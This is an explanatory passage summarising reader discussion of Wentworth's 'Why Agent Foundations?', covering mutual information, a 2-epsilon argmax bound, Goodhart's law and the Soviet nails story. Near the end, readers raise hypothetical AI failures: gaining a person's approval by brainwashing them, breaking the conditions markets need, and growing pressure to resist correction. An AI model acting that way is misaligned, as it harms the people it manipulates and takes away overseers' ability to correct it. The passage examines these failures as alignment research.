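This is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two variables and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. In the example it is about 0.64 nats. If it were zero, nobody could learn anything about the secret from the signal alone.

In the discussion of *Why Agent Foundations?*, a reader called TLW objected that nobody can confirm that the mutual information is exactly zero, since even two independent coins may happen to match in a short series of tosses. Wentworth replied that a small error is harmless if it is small everywhere. Suppose that the score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every plan. If $a^*$ has the highest score and $b$ the highest true value, then

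$$v(a^*) \ge s(a^*) - \varepsilon \ge s(b) - \varepsilon \ge v(b) - 2\varepsilon.$$

So argmax loses at most $2\varepsilon$. Wentworth concludes that Goodhart problems come from proxies that fail to generalise, not from approximation itself. The proof is correct, but like Tětek and colleagues' result for maximisers, it helps only if the score is nearly right about everything. In the factory, $\varepsilon$ is 10, the entire range of the ratings. TLW pointed out that a finite sample doesn't bound the error in mutual information, so the engineers would have to rely on knowing how the device works.

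Another reader found a gap in the example. Suppose a secret bit and the device's electricity use are independent coin tosses, and the radio signal shows whether they match. The signal has zero mutual information with the secret, but a spy who can also read the electricity meter can work out the secret. The engineers used the right formula but left out electricity use. A third reader defended the approach, saying that engineers with a proof from stated assumptions at least know where to look when something goes wrong. Wentworth agreed and added that such a proof can rule out many unknown dangers at once.

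Even if such a definition exists for values, people may not be able to write it down directly. Wentworth thinks a pointer to it could be enough, and uses nails as an example. In a well-known story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded weight instead, they got heavy lumps. Competitive markets with reputations for quality produce good nails, although nobody has a formula for what makes a nail good.

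A critic doubted that this carries over to human values, because markets stop working well when a factory owner is clever enough to manipulate them or technology changes too much. Wentworth answered that economists know from the mathematical theory of efficient markets which conditions have to hold for markets to work. That is an advantage over a rating system that might fail without warning, though a powerful AI might break those conditions.

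Another critic thought that even the pointer would be messy. A person's preferences can contradict each other and may involve things that don't exist, such as ghosts, so "do what this person prefers" isn't a clear instruction. Telling the AI to do whatever the person will approve of in hindsight is clearer, but the AI could get that approval by brainwashing them. What the AI should do instead is partly a question of values, and the critic expected the answer to be messy too. Wentworth thought that concepts often look messy until someone finds the right definition, as he had seen in biology.

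One reader argued that how exact the target needs to be depends on how strongly AI systems are pushed towards resisting correction as they become more capable. Nobody knows how strong that pressure is, but if it is moderate, a soft optimiser with a roughly correct target might be good enough. The reader saw this as an alternative to both hoping that alignment turns out to be easy and finding a perfect definition.
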